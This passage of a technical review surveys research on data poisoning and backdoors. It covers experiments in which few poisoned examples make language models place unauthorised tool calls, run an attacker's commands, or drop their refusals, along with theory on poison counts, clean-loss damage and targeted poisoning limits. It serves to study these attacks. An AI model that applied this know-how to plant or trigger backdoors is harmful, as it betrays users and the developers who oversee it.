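Later experiments support the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but the number needed varies widely. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to make an unauthorised tool call when the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately over 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when the poison made up almost half of the data, but runs with about 1,000 or more commonly did. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with the same data and almost the same training loss had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

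The clean data ranged only from 795 to 3,181 examples, so this is a much narrower test of dilution than the one on Llama. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the successfully backdoored models also made the unauthorised call fairly often without the trigger. An optimal classifier would not do this, because the date perfectly separates poisoned from clean examples at any ratio.

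At the low end, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that 23 poisoned examples, about 4% of a small fine-tuning set, gave over 90% attack success in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and that 15 or fewer were enough in a 7-billion-parameter model. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that in reinforcement learning, attack success stayed similar across training sets of different sizes as long as the amount of poison was constant.

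Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more demanding behaviour. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained each model on clean data to operate a computer, and checked whether it would run an attacker's command when the trigger appeared. They counted the attack as successful on a prompt if any of 32 attempts worked. With a rare string as the trigger and a model with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents and 20% with about 500,000. Each figure comes from a single run, and a run with about 50,000 documents reached only 0.8%, so the lowest figures are mostly noise.

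All the models in the experiment were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number and the share of poisoned documents rose and fell together, and the experiment can't separate their effects. With a more ordinary trigger and 0.1% of the data poisoned, the attack's success rate was 13% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for one with 1.7 billion and 93% for one with 4 billion. The optimal predictor for the pretraining data is the same in all three cases, so these differences come from the learner.

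However, larger models are not always easier to attack. *ToxScreen* (2026) found no clear pattern across models. A backdoor that causes misclassification worked almost every time in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but at most 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet Llama-3.1-8B was the most susceptible model to a backdoor that disables refusals.

The near-constant number is consistent with the ideal analysis, in which clean data without the trigger does not change the optimal prediction for inputs that contain it. But the analysis does not explain why 250 documents are enough but 100 are not, or why one task takes 20 examples and another 1,000.

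### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In some experiments, adding clean data makes a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a language model to answer everything in German and had it write lists of numbers. They attached the user name Michael to these requests and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of the lists, none of which contained any German. The copy still answered in English. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, the copy answered 72% of prompts from Michael in German and none from anyone else.

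Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so longer training was not the cause. Training on twenty times as many poisoned examples without clean data produced German answers at most 4% of the time. In a training set of 30,000 examples, the backdoor was strongest when 30% were poisoned, and it disappeared when all of them were.

A small image classifier behaved similarly. Its training data contained 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label 7, along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5%. The network classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7s almost every time, with or without the added images.

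The ideal analysis is correct for the digits from 0 to 4, the only ones it covers. A patched 8 never occurs in the training distribution, so no label for it is more probable than another. This situation arises constantly with language models, because almost every prompt is new.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing number lists) and the trigger (a name) always appear together, so either could account for the German influence. Training favours the task because it is the larger feature. Clean examples of the same task rule out that explanation, and training then links the influence to the name.

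With m poisoned and n clean examples, the fraction of the trait that carries over to new prompts with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/m + c/(a + qn)).

The number *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent the penalty on large weights, which acts like adding *a* examples of the task alone and *c* examples of the trigger alone, all without the trait.

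As an illustration, Clarke and colleagues set a to 50 and c to 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. As n grows further, the share of poison falls to zero, but L approaches 1/(1 + c/m), which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This limit is 77% for 5,000 poisoned examples, 25% for 500 and 3% for 50.

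This matches the experimental finding that about 500 poisoned examples were necessary even with 100,000 clean ones, but it does not cover all the results. With very little poison, more clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average batch contained fewer than one poisoned example. With plain SGD instead of AdamW, a variant of Adam, the model never learned to answer Michael in German.

The type of clean data also matters, so the rule that only the number of poisoned examples counts holds only for some kinds. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, training produced no German answers. Clarke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which diluting the poisoned data weakened the attack, including a backdoor in human preference data that failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

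### A vote among nearest neighbours

Wang and colleagues conjectured that whether an attack can succeed with a vanishing share depends on the clean data and the learning algorithm. They suggest k-nearest neighbours as an example, which gives each input the majority label among the k closest training examples. Their bound does not settle the conjecture, because it divides the average loss by α and so becomes useless when α is tiny.

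Suppose the trigger moves inputs so far from all clean data that the m poisoned examples are the closest ones to any triggered input, and that the nearest clean examples all share a different label. If m is smaller than k, the vote in a k-nearest-neighbor classifier is m against k − m, so the attacker wins when m is more than half of k.

The table shows the smallest winning number for three ways of choosing k, where k is rounded to an odd number and N is the size of the training set.

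| Choice of k | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Always 99 | 50 (0.5%) | 50 (0.005%) |
| About √N | 51 (0.5%) | 501 (0.05%) |
| About 1% of N | 51 (0.5%) | 5,001 (0.5%) |

The same attack on the same data can need a constant number of poisoned examples, a constant share of the training set, or something in between. This depends on k, a setting that the optimal classifier does not have. With k = 1, one poisoned example is enough at any N.

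For this rule to approach the Bayes-optimal classifier as the data grow, k must grow without limit while k/N shrinks to zero. Any fixed share of poison then eventually supplies more than half of the neighbours, as the ideal analysis predicts, but a fixed number of poisoned examples eventually supplies less than half, even though the attacker's label is optimal at every positive share. The ideal analysis doesn't cover a fixed number of poisoned examples because it keeps α fixed while N grows.

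All of this assumes that the trigger moves inputs away from the clean data. If clean examples lie as close to a triggered input as poisoned ones do, its nearest neighbours include both in their local proportions. For large k, the vote then follows the flipping condition, so the result depends on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number.

### Spare capacity

A learner that fits every training example will fit the poisoned ones too, however much clean data it has. In *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), Manoj and Blum develop this into a theory based on the number of poisoned examples. They assume that there are two labels and that some function in the class available to the learner labels all clean data correctly. The learner uses empirical risk minimization (ERM), which here means choosing a function from that class that makes as few errors as possible on the training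 set.

Their central quantity is memorisation capacity. It is the largest number k for which there are k separate, non-empty sets of inputs such that, for every choice of one label per set, some function in the class assigns those labels and still agrees with the true rule on clean data with probability 1.

Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor attack can succeed if this capacity is at least one, counting only sets that the attacker can reach by adding a trigger, and that no attack meets their criteria if it is zero. When an attack exists, it is enough to plant a constant multiple of

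(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε

poisoned examples. The attack then fails on at most a share ε of triggered inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. V is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of points that its functions can label in every possible way.

The amount of clean data does not appear in this formula. Some function in the class fits the clean and poisoned examples perfectly, so the learner makes no training errors, including on the poison. A function that fits that many random poisoned examples perfectly will rarely make an error on new triggered inputs. The earlier bounds, based on average error, divide by α because the learner's errors could all fall on the poison, which cannot happen when training error is zero.

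Whether a linear classifier has capacity depends on the data. If clean inputs have d coordinates but lie in an s-dimensional subspace, the capacity is at least d − s. For example, if 100 pixels are always black in a set of 784-pixel images, the capacity is at least 100, and each of those pixels could carry a trigger. If there are enough unused dimensions, even a random direction works as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions are unused.

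The capacity is zero if the clean inputs fill a convex region, leaving no gaps. Any change to the dividing boundary then gives the wrong label to a wedge of clean inputs, so the classifier can't learn a backdoor without making errors on clean data.

A more flexible class can have capacity even when the clean data leave no gaps. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true label switches s times over that interval. If the learner may use up to d switches, its capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because memorising a point with the opposite label takes two extra switches. Manoj and Blum call this excess capacity, meaning flexibility that the clean task does not need. The Bayes-optimal classifier can be any function, so a population-level analysis assumes unlimited excess capacity.

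The formula gives a sufficient number of poisoned examples, which may be far more than necessary. For a linear classifier on 784 pixels, V is 785, and the formula gives about 7,900 examples times the unknown constant for a 10% failure rate with 95% confidence. Large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the formula, read literally, would suggest that they need more poison than small ones, contrary to what Hu and colleagues found. Manoj and Blum note that VC dimension doesn't explain how neural networks generalise.

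### A single poisoned example

With a specific training method, the sufficient number can drop to one. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* considers a linear classifier with weights w and labels of +1 and −1. Training minimises

½|w|² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − y · score(x)),

where C sets the importance of the examples relative to the penalty on large weights. The attacker adds one example of length r with the label +1.

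The simplest case is a direction in which all clean inputs are zero, such as a pixel that is always black. The condition is then r > 1/√C. To see why, let v be the weight in that direction. It affects only the poisoned example, so training chooses v to minimise

½v² + C · max(0, 1 − rv).

A small increase in the weight v lowers the loss at a rate of Cr and raises the penalty at a rate of v. The weight therefore grows until it reaches Cr or 1/r, whichever is smaller. If r is greater than 1/√C, the smaller value is 1/r, and the poisoned example gets a score of exactly 1.

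At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the poisoned example to the input. If clean scores always lie between −B and B, adding B times the example raises any score to at least zero, which gives the target label. Training fits the other weights as it would without the poison, so clean predictions don't change. Both results hold for a clean data set of any size.

If clean inputs do vary in the chosen direction, the condition becomes

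r > ½ · (nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)).

Here n is the number of clean examples, R is the greatest length of a clean input, and τ is an upper limit on the cosine of the angle between the poisoned input and any clean one. When τ is zero, the required length reduces to 1/√C. Otherwise it grows in proportion to n, because every clean example might pull the weight in the other direction. With 50,000 clean examples of 3,072 coordinates each, the size of CIFAR-10, a random direction has a τ below 0.1 with over 99% probability. At τ = 0.1, the poisoned example would have to be about 5,000 times as long as the longest clean one.

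The extension to neural networks covers wide networks with ReLU activations, no bias terms and weights that change little during training. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so a large enough multiple of the poisoned example dominates any input the attacker adds it to. The attacker must also know how quickly the output can change near the poisoned example.

In tests on seven data sets, including spam and phishing detection, MNIST and CIFAR-10, one poisoned example was enough to plant a backdoor. In the classification tasks, every triggered test input got the attacker's label, while performance on clean data fell at most slightly. The poisoned examples could be much shorter than the bounds require. On three of the data sets, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean one, although on CIFAR-10 the trigger added at test time was about four times that length.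 The tests did not cover whether a filter for unusual inputs would catch the attack.

The paper presents this as an answer to the question that Wang and colleagues left open. For these learners, a vanishing share of poisoned examples can be enough if the attacker knows an unused direction or can make the poison longer as the data set grows. This result can't be inferred from the optimal classifier, because it depends on a linear model extending what it learned at one point to the whole space.

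### Adding or averaging the losses

The regression model and the one-poison theorem both sum the losses of all examples while keeping the penalty on the weights fixed, so a fixed number of poisoned examples keeps its influence as clean data is added. With m identical poisoned examples in an unused direction, the condition becomes r > 1/√(mC), which still doesn't depend on the amount of clean data.

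Many training programs average the losses instead. If they do, and the penalty has a fixed weight λ, each example counts for less as the data set grows. The same calculation then gives

r > √(λ/α),

and the share is back. Diluting the poison a hundredfold would require an example ten times as long.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* finds the same inverse-square-root rule for a linear model trained on the full distribution. For a neuron that also learns to detect the trigger, the required strength grows only with the fourth root of 1/α. The paper offers this as a mechanism consistent with the near-constant number of documents. Yet Souly and colleagues reduced α by a factor of 22 in their experiments, which would require a trigger 4.7 times as strong under the linear model's rule and 2.2 times as strong under the neuron's. Text has no obvious measure of trigger strength, but they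 made the poisoned documents in the same way at every model size, and success didn't fall.

In pretraining, the combined effect of poisoned documents may be closer to a sum than to an average over the dataset. A poisoned document changes the weights when the model trains on it, and the size of that change depends on the batch and the learning rate, not directly on how many documents follow. Later clean batches can undo the change, but in the language-switching experiments they did so slowly.

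## How clean performance falls as the poisoned share grows

A trigger can start to work at a near-constant number of poisoned documents, such as the 250 reported by Souly and colleagues, but the poisoned share α matters for how much worse the model becomes on ordinary text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures this damage as the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, compared with an otherwise identical model trained without poison. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a small relative increase in perplexity almost equals the absolute increase in loss.

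Their standard population-level prediction is that damage grows as α². In their training runs it grew as some other power of α.

### Why the damage should grow as a square

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and the value θ₀ minimises its loss on clean data. Near θ₀, the clean loss has a slope of H(θ − θ₀), where H is its curvature. Let s be the slope of the loss on poisoned data at θ₀. At the minimum of the mixture's loss, the two slopes cancel:

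(1−α)H(θ − θ₀) + αs ≈ 0.

For small α, the parameter therefore moves by about −αs/H, in proportion to the poisoned share. Clean loss is flat at its minimum and rises with the square of the distance from it, so

rise in clean loss ≈ ½H(θ − θ₀)² ≈ α²s²/(2H).

Doubling α doubles the shift and quadruples the damage. Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of parameters, under these assumptions:

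- The learner has unlimited data, so it minimises the exact loss on the mixture.
- Training reaches the minimum.
- Both losses are analytic near θ₀, which means that a power series describes them there.
- The clean loss curves upwards in every direction from θ₀.
- The loss used for evaluation also has its minimum at θ₀.
- The distribution of the poison stays the same as α changes.

The result is called an "analyticity barrier" because, under these assumptions, the damage can contain only whole-number powers of α, and the first-power term vanishes at the minimum. It also holds for models that aren't Bayes-optimal, even those from a very restricted class, as long as training finds the best member of that class.

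A Bayes-optimal classifier has no smooth parameters, since its label for an input flips abruptly, but its clean error can follow the same rule. If the hostile annotator marks a share α of legitimate email as spam, and the clean spam probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the optimal label changes only for emails whose clean probability falls below one half by less than α/(2(1−α)). For small α, both the number of these emails and the average error added by mislabelling one grow in proportion to α. Clean error therefore rises by α²/(4(1−α)²), which is about 0.3 percentage points for α = 10% and 0.003 percentage points for α = 1%.

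### Training runs on web text

Halder and colleagues trained language models from scratch on C4, a large collection of web pages. They chose the amount of training using a rule from early research on how loss depends on model size.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 8.7 billion | 64 |
| 388 million | 12.8 billion | 33 |
| 490 million | 13.9 billion | 28 |
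| 774 million | 16.5 billion | 21 |
| 1.29 billion | 39.9 billion | 31 |

Each poisoned example was a short chat in which the user's message repeated one unusual character ten times in a row. In one set of runs the assistant replied with text made from 256 random bytes, and in another with a French translation of the opening of an English document. The researchers inserted these chats at random between the clean documents until the chats made up the desired share of tokens. Every 500 steps, they tested the poisoned and clean models on the same clean text.

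With both kinds of poison, the damage roughly followed a power law,

damage ≈ Cαᵃ,

but the exponent a was not a whole number and changed during training. In the smaller models it started near 1 and fell towards 0, the value at which the damage no longer depends on the share. In the larger models it started near 1 and rose. At the end of the planned training, both a and C were higher for larger models in the runs with random text. Larger models therefore suffered more at high shares, but on the fitted curves they suffer less once the share is low enough.

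These models differed in training as well as size. The smallest had three times as many training tokens per parameter as the 774-million-parameter model, and the exponent depends on the stage of training. The rule also gives about 20 billion tokens for the largest model, half the number the paper lists.

An ideal predictor would lose almost nothing in these runs. Ordinary web pages practically never contain the trigger, so once a clean document is under way, the poison has no bearing on what comes next. The predictor only has to reserve some probability for the chance that a new document is a poisoned chat. If poisoned chats make up a share a₀ of documents, this costs −ln(1−a₀), or about a₀, per clean document. With a share of 1% and 500 tokens per document, perplexity rises by 0.002%. (This tiny cost is proportional to the share instead of its square. The clean optimum gives the chats a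 probability of exactly zero, which a model with smooth parameters can approach but never reach, so the theorem doesn't apply.)

Any larger damage must then come almost entirely from limits of the actual learner, such as its size and training length. One source is the reduced amount of clean text. The poisoned and clean models trained on the same total number of tokens, so the poisoned model saw a share α less clean text. If loss falls as a power of the amount of clean text, losing a small share α raises the loss in proportion to α.

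*Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) similarly treats corruption as a reduction in useful data. It adds a measure of data quality to a standard formula that predicts loss from model size and data volume. In its experiments, loss changed predictably with the amount of injected noise, and the models tolerated moderate corruption. Halder and colleagues object that this formula depends smoothly on the poisoned share and gives no reason to expect a fractional exponent or one that changes during training.

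### One poisoned example among a few clean ones

Limited data can make the α² rule fail even when the distribution is not unusual. Suppose a model has many parameters, each example affects only one of them, and the learner sets each parameter to the average of the examples that affect it. Every clean example has the correct value, and every poisoned example is too high by 10.

If α is 1% and each parameter has a million examples, about 10,000 of them are poisoned. Every parameter is off by about 0.1, and the average squared error is 0.01. If each parameter has only four examples, about 96% of the parameters have no poisoned examples and are exactly right. The other 4% usually have one poisoned example and three clean ones, which moves the parameter by 2.5 and gives a squared error of 6.25. The average squared error over all parameters is then about 0.25, which is 25 times as high as with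 a million examples each.

If α falls to 0.01%, the average squared error with a million examples per parameter falls by a factor of 10,000, because every error shrinks a hundredfold. With four examples per parameter, the average squared error falls only by a factor of 100, because the affected parameters are a hundred times rarer but each is still off by 2.5.

For n examples per parameter and poisoned values that are off by b, the average squared error is

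b² · [α² + α(1−α)/n].

The α² term dominates when α is well above 1/n, so that a typical parameter has several poisoned examples. Below 1/n, most parameters have none and the damage is proportional to α. The exponent therefore depends on the order in which the limits are taken. It is 2 if n goes to infinity before α goes to zero, and 1 if α goes to zero at a fixed n.

A population-level analysis lets n grow first, while keeping n fixed corresponds to the proportional regime from the analysis of linear backdoors.

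### Heavy tails and a cap on influence

In Halder and colleagues' solvable model, each example also affects one parameter, but two additions lower both exponents. The clean data are heavy-tailed, meaning very large examples are rare but not negligible, and the learner truncates the data, which limits how much any one example can contribute.

The learner fits each parameter by least squares, dividing the sum of the input-label products by the sum of the squared inputs. In the clean data, the chance that a squared input exceeds t is t^(−q). With a tail parameter q of 2, one squared input in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. Truncation caps each example's contribution to either sum at a level τ.

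A low cap τ limits the poisoner, because poisoned labels in this model are wrong by a fixed fraction of τ. But it also cuts the largest clean examples, and it reduces the two sums by different amounts, so the fitted parameter is wrong even without poison. A higher cap reduces this error but gives the poison more influence. The learner picks the τ with the lowest total damage, measured against a clean model with no cap.

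With unlimited data for each parameter, the clean error is proportional to the part of the clean average that lies above the cap, which shrinks like τ^(−(q−1)). The poison adds an error proportional to ατ. The damage is the square of their sum:

(Aτ^(−(q−1)) + Bατ)²,

where A and B are constants. It is lowest when the two errors are of similar size, which requires τ to grow like α^(−1/q). The damage is then proportional to α^(2−2/q).

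In the proportional regime, a parameter has only a few examples. The chance that a clean one exceeds the cap is proportional to τ^(−q), and where this happens the resulting error doesn't shrink as τ grows. The chance that a parameter has a poisoned example is proportional to α, and that single example causes a squared error proportional to τ². The damage is

Kτ^(−q) + Eατ²,

with constants K and E. The best cap now grows like α^(−1/(q+2)), and the damage is proportional to α^(q/(q+2)).

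The table shows the exponents and, in brackets, the factor by which the damage falls when α falls a hundredfold.

| Tail parameter q | Unlimited data per parameter | Proportional regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 (22) | 0.43 (7) |
| 2 | 1 (100) | 0.5 (10) |
| 3 | 1.33 (464) | 0.6 (16) |
| 4 | 1.5 (1,000) | 0.67 (22) |
| Very large | 2 (10,000) | 1 (100) |

The last row matches the example with simple averages because very large examples almost never occur, so the cap does no harm. At q = 2, a defender who removes 99% of the poison reduces the damage by 99% with unlimited data, but by only 90% in the proportional regime. Under the smooth theory, the reduction would be 99.99%.

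Simulations agreed with both formulas for tail parameters from 1.5 to 4. At q = 2, the fitted exponent moved from 1 to 1/2 as the researchers raised the number of parameters per example. The proportional regime has the lower exponent when q is above about 1.24 and the higher exponent when q is below that value.

The α² theorem does not apply to the model, even with unlimited data, because the theorem holds the loss functions and the poison fixed, while the model's cap and poisoned labels both change with α. For the same reason, the exponents apply only to a learner that knows the poisoned share and sets its cap to match, against a poisoner who knows the cap.

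### Training time as truncation

Nobody sets such a cap when training a language model. Halder and colleagues suggest that stopping the training has a similar effect. Near a late checkpoint, they approximate the loss by a quadratic function, which is steep in some directions of parameter space and nearly flat in others. Along a direction with curvature λ, training for a time T (the sum of the learning rates over all steps) covers a fraction

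1 − e^(−λT)

of the distance to the minimum. If λT is 5, that is 99%. If λT is 0.1, it is about 10%.

A constant push of strength f from the poison would eventually move the model by f/λ, which is large in flat directions, where λ is small. After training for time T, the poison has moved the model by f(1−e^(−λT))/λ, which is never more than fT, so T acts as a cap on 1/λ. Longer training lets the model learn more of the clean signal in flat directions, but it also lets the poison move the model further in those directions.

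This needs many nearly flat directions, so that 1/λ has a heavy tail. Halder and colleagues looked for such a tail in a clean model with 168 million parameters. The share of directions flatter than a given curvature fell roughly as the curvature to the power 0.3, so lowering the threshold a hundredfold reduced the share only to about a quarter. The evidence for a power law is weak. By the paper's own error limits, the reliable range covers only a factor of about 16 in curvature, and the estimated power rose from 0.23 to 0.32 within that range.

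They then assume that the clean signal still to be learned shrinks like T^(−β), while the displacement caused by the poison grows like T^γ. Comparing a poisoned and a clean model after the same amount of training gives

damage ≈ uα + vα²,

where u and v depend on T but not on α. The α term appears because a model that stops early is not at the minimum of the clean loss, so even a small displacement can change the loss in proportion to its size. A mismatch between the training loss and the evaluation loss has the same effect.

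If the training time grows like α^(−1/(β+γ)) as α shrinks, the two terms stay in balance and the damage follows a power law with exponent 2β/(β+γ). The measured power of 0.3 and the paper's neutral choices for its other constants give β = 0.65, γ = 0.5 and an exponent of about 1.13. This would require training 55 times as long for each hundredfold drop in α, but the experiments used the same training time for every poisoned share.

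At a fixed training time, uα + vα² is the sum of a linear term and a quadratic term. If both coefficients are positive, its slope on a log-log plot is between 1 and 2 and depends on the range of shares. That could explain the larger models' exponents without a heavy tail, but it can't explain exponents below 1, like those of the smaller models. Halder and colleagues derive an exponent of 0 for the smaller models by evaluating each share at its own crossover time, when the two terms are equal. The fitted curves instead compare different shares at about the same point in training.

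The proportional regime gives exponents below 1, but nobody has shown that the smaller models are in it. In the solvable model, that regime begins when α falls below the ratio of parameters to examples. Halder and colleagues suggest that the power law looks more stable in larger models because those models have a smaller ratio. But by raw counts, the 774-million-parameter model has a larger ratio (0.047 parameters per training token) than the smallest model (0.016). Their argument therefore depends on an "effective" number of parameters and examples, which they don't measure. They present the link to language models as a plausible mechanism and say that several of its assumptions remain untested.

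The choice of exponent matters most at poisoned shares far below those in the experiments, which used more poison than backdoor studies do. Suppose 1% of poison raises perplexity by 1%. Souly and colleagues successfully backdoored their largest model with a poisoned share of 0.00016%. At that share, an exponent of 1/2 predicts a rise of 0.013%, an exponent of 1 predicts 0.00016%, and an exponent of 2 predicts less than a millionth of a per cent. The solvable model gives a reason to expect the exponent to change as the share falls, so a curve fitted at high shares is unreliable for estimating the damage at such low ones.

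## Targeted poisoning: limits that bind every learner

The damage from a given amount of poison usually depends on the learner, as the exponents for clean loss did. But some theorems hold for every possible training algorithm, and several of these concern an attacker who knows which input the model will have to classify.

### Instance-targeted poisoning

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, gave this kind of attack a general definition. A loan applicant, for example, might alter a bank's training data so that the model approves that one application. The steps are as follows:

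1. The adversary chooses a distribution of labelled examples.
2. The learner's n training examples and one test example all come from this distribution.
3. The adversary sees all of them and replaces up to a share α of the training examples.
4. The learner trains on the result and predicts the test label, without knowing in advance which input the adversary is targeting.

The adversary can choose a different poisoned training set for each test example. An error rate of 99% means that for 99% of test examples, the adversary could have produced a training set that makes the model wrong on that example. The model may still be accurate everywhere else, so the figure doesn't mean that one poisoned training set ruins the model.

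An adversary who doesn't know the test input is much weaker. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that a learner that knows the distribution of the unlabelled inputs can keep its error to about α against this adversary.

### The poisoned coin

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* starts with the biased coin from the first section, which stands for a single input with two possible labels. The learner receives n tosses, a fraction α of which the adversary may have altered, and must predict one more. Its excess error is how much its error rate exceeds that of the Bayes-optimal classifier, which predicts using the true probability p of heads.

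With enough clean tosses, predicting the majority side is close to optimal. If the coin is fair, n is 10,000 and α is 1%, the adversary can alter 100 tosses. For example, if the test toss is heads, the adversary turns heads into tails until tails have the majority. This fails only if there were at least 5,100 heads, two standard deviations above the average. The learner is therefore wrong about 98% of the time instead of 50%.

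More data makes this worse. With a million tosses, the adversary can alter 10,000, which is 20 standard deviations in the number of heads, so the attack practically always works. It then also works on any coin with p between 49% and 51%.

### Hedging

A learner can be made less vulnerable to poisoning by randomizing its prediction when the data are close to even. Suppose its probability of predicting heads rises linearly from 0 when the observed share of heads is 1/2 − w to 1 when it is 1/2 + w. With many tosses, this rule has two drawbacks.

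The learner sometimes predicts the less likely side. For a coin with p = 1/2 + v, it predicts tails with probability 1/2 − v/(2w), which raises the chance of error by 2v. The average increase in error is the product of these two quantities, which is largest at v = w/2, where it equals w/4.

The adversary can also move the observed share of heads by α in whichever direction is wrong for the test toss. This raises the chance of error by α/(2w). The worst excess error is therefore

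w/4 + α/(2w).

A small w leaves the learner nearly as vulnerable as the majority rule, and a large w makes it guess too often. The best choice is w = √(2α), which gives an excess error of √(α/2). For α = 1%, that is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 50 for the majority rule.

The paper describes another way to get the same effect. The learner picks about 1/α tosses at random and follows their majority. With α = 1%, it looks at about 100 tosses, of which the adversary has altered one on average, and a single toss rarely decides the majority. The worst excess error is about 9 points, but the learner ignores nearly all its data.

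The learner doesn't have to keep its random choices secret. Suppose it draws a number r between 0 and 1 and predicts heads if its probability of heads is above r. An adversary who sees r before altering the tosses can change the prediction only if r lies within α/(2w) of that probability, on the side that the attack needs. At α = 1% the chance of this is 3.5%, the same amount counted above. The adversary has to choose the coin before the learner draws r, so it can't choose a coin to suit r. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* extends this argument to all learning problems with two labels.

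### Why rules without randomness fail

The adversary knows the learner's deterministic rule for using the tosses before choosing the coin. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) showed that every such rule fails on some coin.

Let F(p) be the probability that the rule predicts heads after n clean tosses of a coin with bias p. If F(0) is 1 or F(1) is 0, the rule is always wrong about one of the two coins that always land on the same side. Otherwise, F goes from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1. F is a polynomial in p, so it is continuous and equals 1/2 at some bias q.

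The adversary chooses the coin with bias q. The rule then predicts heads on a set of toss sequences with total probability one half, and tails on the rest. By a theorem of Michel Talagrand, almost every sequence can be moved into either set by changing at most about √(n ln 2n) tosses. For a million tosses, that is about 3,800 changes, or 0.4% of the data. The adversary can therefore force a wrong prediction with probability at least 1 − 1/n, whereas a learner who knew q would err at most half the time.

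The share of the training data that an adversary must poison shrinks towards zero as n grows, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a small excess error at any fixed α. Hanneke and colleagues prove more generally that an adversary can force any deterministic learner to have at least twice the error of the best available rule.

### A limit that no coin-guesser escapes

Randomised learners also have a limit, because the argument uses only the fact that each learner has its own function F. For a randomised learner, F includes the learner's random choices.

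Suppose α = 1% and the coins' chances of landing heads range from 40% to 60%. To do well on the coins at both ends, the learner needs F to rise from near 0 to near 1 across this range. If the range is divided into ten steps of two percentage points, at least one step must account for a tenth or more of the total rise.

The adversary picks the coin in the middle of that step. It then alters about 1% of the training tosses so that the data look as if they came from the coin at the lower end of the step if the test toss is heads, or the coin at the upper end if it is tails. The excess error is then at least half of F's rise over the step.

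The learner could flatten F by guessing worse at the two ends, but every ten points of probability it puts on the wrong side there add two points of error. Even the best balance leaves an excess error of at least 3.3 points on some coin, so the hedged rule's 7 points are within about a factor of two of what any learner could achieve. The same reasoning gives a limit proportional to √α for other values of α.

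### The general rates

For richer problems, the limits depend on the VC dimension d of the class of rules that the learner competes with. Rules in this class can label some set of d inputs in every possible way, so the set behaves like d separate coins.

If all d coins are equally common, each accounts for 1/d of the training data. The adversary knows which coin the test will use and spends the whole budget on it, so the poisoned share of that coin's tosses is dα. Replacing α by dα in the single-coin result gives an excess error proportional to √(dα). (The full proof draws the coins' biases independently at random, so that the learner can't work out one coin's bias from the others.)

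The table gives the best achievable error, up to constant factors on α and d. All three guarantees require at least 1/α training examples, because with fewer, the adversary can't alter even one.

| Clean data | Learner | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Some rule in the class is perfect | Deterministic or randomised | αd |
| No rule is perfect | Randomised | Best rule's error plus √(αd), up to a logarithmic factor |
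| No rule is perfect | Deterministic | A constant multiple (at least 2) of the best rule's error, plus αd |

The first and third rows come from Hanneke and colleagues, and the second from *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*.

The αd rate for perfect rules comes from rare inputs. Suppose one input is very common, d−1 others each have probability α/2, and the learner can infer a rare input's label only from its copies in the training data. Each rare input has αn/2 copies on average, and at least half the time it has no more than αn. The adversary can then give every copy the same label, whatever the true label is, so the learner can only guess. Rare inputs make up α(d−1)/2 of all tests, so the error is at least α(d−1)/8. As in the spam example, a few altered examples are enough where clean ones are scarce, and a targeted adversary can exploit this scarcity at each rare input in turn.

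These rates describe how the limits grow, but the proven constants are far apart. For perfect rules, the theorems put the achievable error between αd/32 (or 1%, if that is smaller) and 42αd. For the randomised case, the upper limit on excess error is

36√(αd) · ln(e/(αd)),

which is better than random guessing only if αd is below about one in a million. For a linear classifier on 784-pixel images, where d is 785, both upper limits are above 100% at α = 0.1% and so guarantee nothing. The lower limit for the randomised case, √(αd)/36, is about 2.5 percentage points, given at least 26,000 examples.

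### A learner built for the bound

Hanneke and colleagues achieve the rate of αd with a learner that splits its data into blocks, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. With 100,000 examples and α = 0.1%, it uses 700 blocks of about 143 examples. The adversary can alter 100 examples and so affect at most 100 blocks, one seventh of the total.

On each block, the learner runs a 1994 algorithm whose average error on clean data is at most 7αd here. If fewer than a sixth of the models would be wrong about the test input without poison, then fewer than a third are wrong with it, and the vote is correct. The chance that a sixth or more would be wrong without poison is at most six times their average error, so the vote is wrong with probability at most 42αd. For a rule with a single adjustable threshold, d is 1, so the error is at most 4.2% when α is 0.1%.

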